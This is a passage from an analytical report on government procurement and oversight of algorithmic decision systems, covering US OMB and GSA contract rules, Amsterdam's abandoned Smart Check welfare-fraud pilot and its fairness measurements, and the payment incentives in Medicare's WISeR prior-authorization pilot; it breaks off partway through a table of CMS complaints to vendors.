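Agencies must test the performance of proposed systems before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable". This gives them an opportunity the cities lacked, but the wording lets an agency say that a test was not practicable.

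The terms on monitoring are more exact. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. When the agency runs its own evaluations, it must use data it has defined, which should be as close as possible to the data the system processes in use. The vendor should not have access to that data, since a vendor that knows the test cases can tune its product to pass them. The vendor must also give the agency the access and time it needs to finish the evaluation. The agency may let the vendor run the tests, but it must then supervise them closely and demand results detailed enough to check.

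Even a hidden test cannot correct a badly chosen target variable, such as cost in the health-risk scores. OMB comes closest to addressing this problem in its advice on performance payments, where it tells agencies to consider whether their metrics are "correctly tied to desired business and mission outcomes". Agencies should ask the same question about every acceptance test, whether or not payment depends on the result.

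The memorandum relies on a companion, M-25-21, for human review. According to the law firm Covington (2025), M-25-21 requires agencies using high-impact AI to test it before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train and oversee the people involved, and offer timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies must stop or pause a high-impact system that does not meet these minimum requirements, according to the National Law Review. An appeal helps only people who realise that a decision was wrong and have the energy to contest it.

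The two memoranda bind agencies. A vendor has to do only what the agency puts in the contract, and the agency enforces it. Someone the system wrongly refuses is not a party to that contract and depends on the agency's appeal process.

M-25-22 leaves some of the cities' gaps open. It exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. It is written for contracts that follow a solicitation, so a free tool an employee signs up for seems to fall outside it. It also requires agencies only to consider asking vendors to give notice before adding new AI features.

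The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts through which other federal agencies buy, has written a newer contract clause that deals with some of this. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), covered all kinds of AI. After a round of comments, GSA narrowed the clause to large language models in a June draft. After a second round, it issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause starts on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

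The clause covers chatbots, agents and document tools if a language model is a material feature and the government's data passes through it. It may therefore cover some office software that M-25-22 exempts. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including terms a user accepts with a click. A similar clause would help a city that now accepts the vendor's terms without changes, provided the vendor agreed to it.

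*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the main provisions on performance. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model put accuracy and objectivity first, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty when information is incomplete. The clause as quoted sets no error rate, so a contractor and an agency could easily disagree about whether a model complies.

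The monitoring terms are easier to enforce. The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. The contractor must report any change that materially worsens the model's performance or weakens its safeguards within seven calendar days. The government can suspend use "at any time", whereas the June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. If the government ends the contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order, which is $100,000 on a $400,000 order.

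The clause mainly concerns safeguarding government data. Neither Will nor Wiley mentions a duty to have a person review individual outputs, so an agency that wants such a review should probably write it into the contract.

### Turning "a human will review outputs" into a clause

*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning each ethical principle into a requirement and then into a contract clause. A clause may set a minimum that every bidder must meet, a quality on which the buyer compares bids, or a condition for accepting the finished system. The paper's example for case-handling software requires that staff can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision.

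The approach is sensible, but nobody has tested it in a real purchase yet. Abbasi and colleagues warn that oversight can be "technically present but practically unusable", for instance because staff have too little time. Their example clause would prove that an override button exists, but not that staff have time to decide whether to press it.

The EU's AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems take effect in stages, requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A buyer still has to turn these requirements into numerical terms.

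Suppose a city receives 2,000 applications a month for emergency help with rent. Software recommends approving 1,400 and refusing 600, and the contract includes the clause "a human will review outputs". A clerk who clicked through all 2,000 in an afternoon would arguably satisfy that clause. A testable version of it would answer five questions.

| Question | Term | How the city checks |
|---|---|---|
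| Who reviews? | Benefits officers trained in the rent-aid rules | Staff and training records |
| How many cases? | Every recommended refusal and a random 5% of recommended approvals | System log |
| With what information? | The whole application, its supporting documents and the rule behind the recommendation | Trial with officers before acceptance |
| With how much time? | At least 12 minutes a case on average, and no more than 30 cases a day | System log and staff rota |
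| With what power? | The officer can reverse a recommendation alone, and no refusal takes effect without the officer's signature | Trial, then the log of recommendations and decisions |

The terms concentrate on refusals because a wrong refusal may cost someone their home. (Medicare's WISeR pilot likewise has clinicians review refusals.)

The city can now work out whether it has enough officers to keep its promise, and it is better to do this before signing. Reviewing 600 refusals and 70 approvals at 12 minutes each would take 134 hours a month. If one officer has 110 hours a month for this work, the city needs about 1.2 officers. If it has budgeted for half an officer, each case will get just under five minutes.

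In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement (R) is that people who qualify for help are not wrongly refused it. The specification (S) covers what the software shows, permits and records. The domain assumption (K) is that an officer given the file and 12 minutes will notice a wrong recommendation. This assumption is worth checking because Zick and colleagues cite research showing that people rely too heavily on algorithms' recommendations.

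Before accepting the system, the city could test its officers with 200 made-up applications, 30 of which carry a wrong recommendation to refuse. To pass, the officers would have to catch at least 27 of the 30 and wrongly reverse no more than 17 of the other 170. Without the second condition, they could pass by reversing everything. This test is a better check than counting how often officers overrule the software. If they reverse 2% of refusals, the software may be very good or the officers may be agreeing with almost everything.

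If the catches are independent, officers who normally spot 95% of such errors have about a 94% chance of catching 27 or more, while officers who normally spot 70% have about a 1% chance. The test is small, but it separates careful review from poor review fairly well.

Officers will check more carefully during a test, so the city should also mix ten made-up cases a month, each containing an error, into the real ones. That adds two hours of work and gives 30 planted errors a quarter. If officers catch fewer than 24 of those errors, the clause could require the city to stop using the recommendations until it has found out why.

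The vendor can promise to display the documents, provide the override and keep the log, and the city can withhold payment if the vendor does not. Only the city can provide trained officers and 134 hours of their time. A contract with the vendor is a poor way to hold the city to that, so the staffing terms also belong in a policy that the council or an auditor can enforce.

### Small vendors and slow purchases

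Vendors argue that clauses like these make governments worse customers. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that the June draft departed from commercial practice and would hinder AI adoption. The contractors' group PSC (2026) welcomed several revisions but asked for a phased start and lighter compliance burdens. It also said that passing the clause's duties on to the developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, was unworkable. A small firm that builds a product on such a model may have no contract with the developer that could include those duties.

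The argument that such clauses deter small firms is plausible because much of the cost of compliance does not depend on the size of the sale. If legal work and testing cost $30,000, that is 1.5% of a $2 million contract but 30% of a $100,000 one. Large vendors may also find it easier to refuse a city's terms. But both groups represent companies that sell to the government, and the cities study included no vendors, so it cannot be used to test their claim. It is still unclear how many small firms the clauses deter.

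GSA made some concessions in the final version. Only subcontractors that handle government data have to take on the clause's duties. Models whose code, data and parameters are all public are exempt from the rules on foreign control, but open-weight models are not. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

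OMB tells agencies to secure portable data, clear licences and transparent prices so that they can change suppliers without great expense. These terms may even help small vendors, because they make it easier for a newcomer to replace an established company.

Delay is also a problem, and it can defeat the purpose of the rules. If a formal purchase takes months and a subscription takes a minute, staff have a strong reason to buy the subscription with a purchasing card. The cities responded by sorting systems by risk first. One reviewer told colleagues, "If it's low risk, I'll approve it, and you'll be on your way tomorrow!" The EU's voluntary model clauses for buying AI also vary by risk, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others.

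Sorting by risk would put the rent-aid software under the full terms even if it were free. That need not shut out a small company, since the vendor mostly has to supply a usable screen, an override and a log. The largest continuing cost is the officers' time, which the city would have to pay for no matter which vendor it chose.

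## Success criteria and the pilot of Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's own staff built the model the city wanted to use on welfare applicants, so there was no vendor to negotiate with. The city wrote down its aims, measured bias before launch, consulted welfare recipients and ran a limited pilot. It abandoned the model in November 2023.

Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) was meant to flag welfare applications that deserved a closer look. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the magazine MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law barred the city from handing over applicants' records. The journalists instead sent their tests to city staff, who ran them and returned totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The journalists had to trust those totals. They saw no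 sign of tampering, though some of the city's reruns did not exactly match its earlier results.

### What the city wanted

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. These investigations may delay payments. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review, more than half of them find nothing wrong.

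The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and perform better than its caseworkers. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the main purpose, since people who receive too much have to pay it back.

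Amsterdam officials had reason to worry about bias. The national tax authorities had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over this in 2021.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement (R) was fewer needless investigations, more justified ones and no unfair treatment of groups. The specification (S) was to score each application and flag those above a cut-off. The main domain assumption (K) was that past investigations show which new applications contain errors.

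### What the model did

Smart Check scored applications on 15 features, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) explains why leaving out a sensitive feature is rarely enough. In its example, a school stops considering applicants' nationality but still admits hardly any foreigners, because postcode reveals much the same thing.

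The model was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a score more or less by adding up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff could see which features had raised it. The model flagged every application scoring above 0.56.

A flag led to a human review, not an automatic refusal. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee first checks whether the flagged application merits investigation, a second investigates it, and a third person in another department decides on the benefit. Staff were to be trained not to trust the model too much, and they could also refer applications that it had not flagged.

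The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, with each case labelled as worth investigating or not. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes some of the weaknesses in these records. They covered only an unrepresentative group, the people the city had already chosen to investigate, so they left out the errors it had missed. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation, and caseworkers might have judged some groups more harshly. Label choice bias, the fault in the health-risk scores, was less of a problem here because Amsterdam's label was closer to what the city wanted to know.

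A model trained on such records can also reverse the caseworkers' bias. The city found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Suppose they investigated Dutch applicants on weak suspicion and others only on strong evidence. The files would then contain many Dutch people who had done nothing wrong, and a model would learn to treat similar people as low risk, even if both groups made errors equally often. This might explain why Smart Check's first version had the opposite bias to the caseworkers.

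Fully investigating a random sample of applicants would have produced better labels. But the city would have had to search the finances of people nobody suspected, which it was trying to do less often. If about 3% of applications are fraudulent, a figure the welfare recipients' council used, 3,400 random investigations would have found only about 100 cases of fraud.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

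"No unfair treatment" cannot serve as an acceptance criterion until someone decides what to measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first model, and how fair the model appears depends on which one is used.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the whole group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
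| False discovery rate | Share of flagged people who had nothing wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Share of people with nothing wrong whom the model flags | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the four measures. The exception was the false discovery rate, which was higher for Dutch applicants because a larger share of the flags on them were wrong. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It thought that using the false discovery rate would put too much weight on efficiency.

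This was a reasonable choice, and it gave the team something to test, but it did not guarantee equal treatment of people who had done nothing wrong. The figures in the table imply that about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch applicants in the data had nothing wrong with their applications. Suppose a model wrongly flags 14 of every 100 applicants in each group, and so passes the city's test. For non-Dutch applicants, those 14 come from the 40 with nothing wrong, so an innocent applicant has a 35% chance of being flagged. For Dutch applicants, the 14 come from 53, and the chance is 26%.

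In general, if p is the share of a group that deserves investigation,

false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate.

When p differs between two groups, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot equalise both measures. A change to a model can sometimes improve several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it says that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The city still had to decide which inequality it would accept.

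### Reweighting the old cases

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were, and the team knew the project would end unless they could correct the bias.

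It turned to reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. In the standard version, which *fairmodels* (2021) credits to Kamiran and Calders, each case gets the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

Suppose 1,000 past cases include 400 people with a non-Western nationality, of whom 240 were worth investigating, and 600 with a Western nationality, of whom 260 were. Half of all the cases were worth investigating, so if nationality made no difference, the numbers would be 200 and 300. Each of the 240 gets a weight of 200/240, or 0.83, and each of the 260 gets 300/260, or 1.15. The cases not worth investigating get a weight of 1.25 in the non-Western group and 0.88 in the Western group. After weighting, half of the cases in each group count as worth investigating.

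The weights would correct the original difference if caseworkers' prejudice had produced it, but would make the model learn something false if the difference was real. The method is also designed to achieve statistical parity, whereas the city was judging the model by its false positive share.

After the city corrected for nationality, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of people with Western and non-Western nationalities. The city had not corrected for other characteristics, however, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model balanced by nationality might still be unfair to migrant women, or to those in particular postcodes.

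Internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy. Before the pilot, the city wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model selected applications better than staff did and that it treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### The live pilot

In spring and summer 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through Smart Check, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly more likely than the old process to find applications that warranted one. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Both biases were the reverse of those in the first model.

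The city's account is more favourable. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), a project history on the platform Openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The claim of fewer false positives is hard to reconcile with the journalists' account, because a model that flags more people and is right about equally often must wrongly flag more of them. The city may have meant that false positives made up a slightly smaller proportion of the flags, since reducing that proportion was one of the pilot's goals. The journalists' account is more convincing because they analysed the pilot's totals and described their method.

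It may be fair to call the pilot's results on bias "inconclusive." Suppose equal numbers of men and women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 55 women and 45 men. That is a 22% gap, but even if the model treated the sexes identically, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. For a 22% gap to stand out clearly from chance among 1,600 applications, the model would have had to wrongly flag about 300 people, nearly one in five.

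Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two for bias. The MIT Technology Review article, however, says that a person reviewed the same applications in parallel. This may refer to the employee who checked each flag, but that employee would not have screened the applications that the model did not flag.

### How a balanced model can become skewed

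The reversal may be due to chance or to differences between the new applicants and the old ones. As a much simplified example, suppose a model flags everyone who has received benefits before. In the old data, this describes 20 of every 100 applicants in each group, and 10 of those 20 made no error, so the model wrongly flags 10% of each group. Among the new applications, it describes 30 of every 100 Dutch applicants, 22 of them without errors, and 15 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, 11 of them without errors. The same model now wrongly flags 22% of Dutch applicants and 11% of non-Dutch applicants.

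Openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning* describes a similar problem in an earlier project by Amsterdam's data scientists, where test results looked biased in every respect. All the newer cases used for testing had begun with a report to the city, while some of the older training cases had not. The team mixed old and new cases to check whether this difference was the cause. Mixing can help diagnose the problem, but a deployed model will process only new cases.

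The cut-off was probably wrong too. More than half of Smart Check's training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose half the training cases and 7% of new applications deserve investigation, and nothing else differs. A new application that scores 0.56 has only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94.

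Flagging people at a 9% chance of error makes sense under the a/(a + b) threshold rule only if a missed error is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. The city had set out to reduce needless investigations. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have flagged fewer people by raising the threshold, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

### The welfare recipients' objections

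The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, had opposed the project long before the pilot. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project.

Its three main objections, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, were that using variables such as year of birth to detect fraud was discriminatory, that the algorithm lacked transparency and democratic control, and that processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate.

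The city responded to the first by removing age and other variables that might discriminate. It also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, and later published the model's entry in the Algorithm Register. But it went ahead, with approval from its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported the project because its members feared another scandal.

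None of the changes really answered the objection about proportionality. If caseworkers investigate 7 of every 100 applicants and about 3 of those 7 have done something wrong, even a perfect model would have to score all 100 to spare only about 4 people a needless investigation, though it would also catch whatever the caseworkers miss. The city could reply that caseworkers already read every application. Whether the benefit justifies automated scoring is a political question, and the city could have put it to elected councillors in 2022. They heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote.

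### What made it possible to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. De Zwart had recommended this earlier that month, arguing that the city had not shown enough need for the model to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The city council agreed to the alderman's decision on 17 April 2024.

Several earlier decisions had made it easier to stop the pilot. The team had said the model should lead to fewer investigations and a larger share of justified ones, so an increase in investigations was plainly a failure. It had chosen a fairness measure and got a baseline by applying it to the caseworkers too. The people who ran the pilot expected to stop if it failed, and an elected official had the authority to make them. Brazil's team, by contrast, had never defined the "high hit rate" its colleagues expected.

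The criteria for bias were still vague. None of the published accounts mentions a maximum acceptable gap between groups or the number of applications needed to measure one. Before the pilot, the city defended the model as fairer than its caseworkers. Groot Wassink applied a much stricter test, stopping the model because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. De Koning likewise said the team could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. A pilot of 1,600 applications could not have shown that, and the caseworkers would not have passed such a test either.

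De Koning wanted about 12 more months. If the model wrongly flags 5% of applicants, it would take about 7,400 applications to distinguish a 22% gap between men and women from chance. At the pilot's pace, another year would have brought the total to between roughly 5,400 and 8,000, depending on which account of the pilot's length is right. The extra time might have been enough to tell whether the gap was due to chance. The city could have continued without risk to applicants by returning to its earlier method, in which experts checked the model's flags and the flags had no consequences for applicants.

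Stopping the pilot also restored a process that the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Councillors had already asked the city to explain how it prevented bias in handling welfare applications, and it had replied in a letter (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020). Amsterdam promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but postponed it several times.

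### Should Amsterdam have refused the idea at the start?

De Zwart considers the project "fundamentally a bad idea", however carefully the city tested it. He doubts that a government may legitimately use past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. Amnesty International wants to ban governments from using risk-profiling algorithms, and wants them to stop using such systems before a ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that has checked systems for government ministries, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. In October 2023 the city said that giving up algorithms altogether was neither possible nor desirable, though its examples were milder, such as checking parking payments (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

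Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher whose diagrams appear in Amsterdam's handbook, points out in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that you can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. That is a good reason to run a trial without consequences first, as Amsterdam did, but it also weakens any promise that a live system will not discriminate.

The pilot was good scoping in that it exposed a false domain assumption before the model screened every applicant in the city. But a pilot can only show whether a model does what the city wants, and the Participation Council disputed whether the city should want that. The council's arithmetic was available in March 2022 and did not require a model. If the city had rejected the model then, it would have saved much of the estimated €535,000, though it might never have measured its caseworkers' bias.

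Refusing would also have left the city free to look for a different use. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, and other advocates thought the real problems were benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for documents and the city's distrust of recipients. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Such an algorithm would still process personal data, which the council had also objected to, but a wrong flag might lead only to an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit.

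## Medicare's WISeR pilot, which pays vendors a share of refused spending

In Medicare's WISeR pilot, which began on 1 January 2026, technology companies review doctors' requests for certain treatments and earn money only from refusals. Amsterdam's data scientists, by contrast, earned nothing extra when Smart Check flagged an applicant.

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. In Original Medicare, its traditional form, doctors usually treat a patient first and then send the bill. Regional contractors check only a small percentage of bills before paying them. A few services need approval in advance, called prior authorization. The pilot adds 13 services to that group in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery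 for arthritic knees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*, this is one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in the history of Original Medicare.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, chose one vendor for each state. A doctor in Ohio, for example, can send a request and the patient's records to Innovaccer. A vendor's software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician must review every refusal. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. Doctors can skip the request and treat the patient, but the vendor then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

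### From less waste to refusals that stand

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (June 2025) defines waste as spending that the health system could cut without harming the quality of care or patients' health, and cites an estimate that waste makes up 25% of US health spending. CMS's aim therefore had two parts, reducing spending and avoiding that harm.

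CMS offered vendors a share of the savings on services that fail Medicare's existing coverage rules, because nobody can list in advance which treatments will turn out to be useless. This was practical because CMS had picked services that already had published rules. But failing the rules is a proxy for waste, since a treatment can meet them and still do little good, and a useful one can fail them because the doctor left a test result out of the file.

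To measure spending that never happened, CMS counts a saving whenever a refused request does not lead to a paid claim. The unit of payment in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) is a "payable non-affirmation", a refusal that no later approval or successful appeal has reversed. CMS changed the payment method in an amendment to its agreement with the vendors, and updated the guide on 23 December 2025, nine days before the pilot began.

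In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement (R) is that Medicare stops paying for care that does not help, while patients still get the care they need. The specification (S) is that vendors check each request against the coverage rules. The payment rule adds the domain assumption (K) that a refusal nobody reverses was correct, which is false whenever a patient who qualified for treatment gives up after being refused.

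The assumption is weaker still because vendors may refuse a request for technical errors or too little information. CMS's shorter summary, *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, describes payment as a reward for refusing requests that fail the coverage criteria. But the guide's conditions for payment do not separate clinical refusals from those over paperwork. If a request includes basics such as the patient's Medicare number, refusing it over a missing document appears to earn the vendor a fee as long as the doctor never supplies it.

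### The payment formula

For each refused request that qualifies, CMS calculates

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare recently paid in the area for a visit that included the treatment, leaving out the patient's share of the bill. The discount is the share of 2025 claims for that treatment that the state's ordinary contractor refused as medically unnecessary, since Medicare would presumably have saved that money anyway. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the vendor's score on CMS's quality measures. (The EFF, or Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote in March 2026 that vendors could get up to 20% of savings, but CMS's guide gives 25%.)

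For a hypothetical treatment with a $10,000 benchmark, a 10% discount leaves $9,000, and a quarter of that is $2,250.

| What happens to the request | What the vendor earns |
|---|---|
| The vendor approves it | $0 |
| The vendor refuses it, the refusal stands, and the quality score is 85% or more | $2,250 |
| The same, with a quality score from 60% to 84% | $2,137.50 |
| The same, with a quality score below 60% | $2,025 |
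| The vendor refuses it, then approves a resubmission made within 120 days | $0 |
| The vendor refuses it, and the doctor or patient later wins an appeal | $0, after repaying any fee already received |

When a vendor refuses a bill after treatment, CMS applies the same rate, discount and multiplier to the bill instead of to an average.

The formula measures Medicare's savings only roughly. Suppose 100 doctors request the $10,000 treatment and the ordinary contractor would have refused ten of them. The vendor refuses 20, including those ten. Medicare saves an extra $100,000, but the formula credits the vendor with 20 × $9,000, or $180,000. Medicare then pays the vendor $45,000, which is 45% of the new savings. That share is smaller when the old refusal rate was lower. At 3%, the rate CMS uses in its own illustration, the vendor would get about 29%.

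CMS also does not deduct the cost of any treatment the patient gets instead from the vendor's fee. If the refused patient gets an $8,500 operation, Medicare saves $1,500 on treatment, pays the vendor $2,250 and ends up $750 worse off. CMS planned to watch for such effects, for example by checking whether refusals of pain treatments lead to more surgery or new painkiller prescriptions.

The formula also leaves out what CMS described as the point of the pilot, which was to guide doctors and patients towards better alternatives. CMS requires vendors to explain the rules and suggest other treatments, and it mentions software that could prompt a doctor who is still filling in the request. A vendor earns $2,250 if it refuses a request for a $10,000 treatment, but nothing if its prompt persuades the doctor not to send the request, even though Medicare then saves the full $10,000.

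There is still a serious argument for sharing savings. Original Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to provide more, and CMS normally pays its contractors for the cost of reviewing bills whether or not they find waste. A vendor paid from the savings may look harder for waste. CMS could keep some of that incentive by paying the same fee for correct approvals and correct refusals, with auditors judging which were correct. A vendor would then gain nothing by refusing a borderline request, but it would also have less reason to pursue difficult fraud cases.

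### How strongly the safeguards act

CMS argues that its payment method discourages wrongful refusals, and its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* promises that vendors "will be financially penalized for inappropriate denials". But a vendor that refuses a request and later reverses itself earns $0, the same as if it had approved the request at once. Its only losses are the cost of the extra work and possibly some of its quality score.

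The cost of resubmissions may deter vendors from wrongly refusing cheap treatments, but it does little to deter them from wrongly refusing expensive ones. Suppose that having a clinician refuse a request costs the vendor $50 more than approving it automatically, and that reversing a wrongful refusal takes one resubmission, which costs the vendor $100. On the $10,000 treatment, the vendor comes out ahead if more than about 6% of its wrongful refusals stand. On a treatment with a $600 benchmark, where a refusal earns $135, about 64% would have to stand.

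The clinician's review is the only safeguard before a refusal goes out. It should catch obvious software errors, and it makes refusing more expensive than approving. But the clinician works for the vendor, and CMS's guide sets no minimum time per case or daily case limit.

Unlimited resubmission protects patients better when their doctors have the staff to use it. A doctor can also ask to discuss the case with a clinician who has expertise in the condition. But part of the burden falls on patients. Providers in the pilot reported that elderly patients were making more return visits solely to strengthen the paperwork, according to RISE's *New report*.

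If a doctor resubmits a refused request after 120 days, CMS treats it as a new request. The vendor keeps its fee for the first refusal even if it approves the late request, and it can earn a second fee if it refuses again. CMS's FAQ gives a simpler rule, that a vendor gets only one payment per patient.

A successful appeal takes away the vendor's whole fee for a case, but few of the patients who most need an appeal get one. To appeal a refused request, a doctor must first treat the patient, bill Medicare and have its ordinary contractor reject the bill. Before treatment, the doctor must warn the patient that Medicare is not expected to pay. A patient who then goes without treatment has no rejected bill to appeal, and the vendor keeps its fee.

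Audits come closest to testing the requirement, because CMS checks whether a vendor's decisions follow the coverage rules, but their automatic effect on pay is small. A vendor can lose 15% of the available quality points without losing any money, and the worst score costs it only 10% of its fees. A vendor with 1,000 paid refusals at $2,250 each could offset a drop from the best score to the worst with 112 more paid refusals.

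A stronger automatic penalty would apply the error rate in an audit to all of a vendor's fees. If auditors found that 16 of 200 randomly chosen refusals were wrong, the vendor would repay 8% of what it had earned, or a multiple of that to deter wrong refusals. CMS already has the discretion to impose harsher penalties by withholding payment or removing a vendor from the pilot, and a company hoping to keep its place until 2031 has good reason to avoid them. But the threat works only if vendors believe CMS will carry it out. In June 2026, Democratic lawmakers asked CMS for its audit results, the number of decisions overturned after discussions between clinicians, and its criteria for removing vendors (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

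CMS also exempts doctors and other providers whose requests a vendor nearly always approves. To qualify, a provider must submit at least ten requests in an assessment period of up to a year and have 90% of them approved. The first exemptions are due in July 2026, and each lasts at least a year. An exemption removes both the paperwork and the vendor's chance to earn fees on that provider's requests.

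But the vendor's own decisions determine which providers reach the 90% approval rate needed for exemption. A provider that sends 20 requests can have two refused and still be exempt, but not three. A vendor that refuses too many requests therefore also exempts too few providers, so the exemption gives providers the least protection from the strictest vendors. Vendors may set a lower threshold but not a higher one.

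### What CMS's records show about the first three months

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages that EFF published on 8 September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of over 800 more on 27 October.

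The records show that vendors missed the three-day limit on many requests, one of which went unanswered for 83 days. Two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix Health, the vendor for Washington, refused more than it approved. EFF's summary of the records doesn't give comparable rates for all six vendors. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports that when the magazine asked vendors about refusals, Humata Health in Oklahoma and Cohere Health in Texas both referred it to CMS.

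A refusal rate above 50% is a warning sign, but it does not show that Virtix was wrong half the time. CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, doctors were new to the process, and some refusals may have concerned paperwork that doctors later corrected. But CMS treats a 90% approval rate as a sign that a provider follows the rules. Either very few doctors in Washington were near that standard, or Virtix was refusing requests it should have approved.

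CMS had its own doubts. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters the agency sent to four of the six vendors between January and March.

| Vendor | CMS's complaint | Vendor's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | On 6 February, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes of the backlog |
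| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Its online portal was still not working by 5 February, after CMS had extended the deadline by a month | None in the released records |
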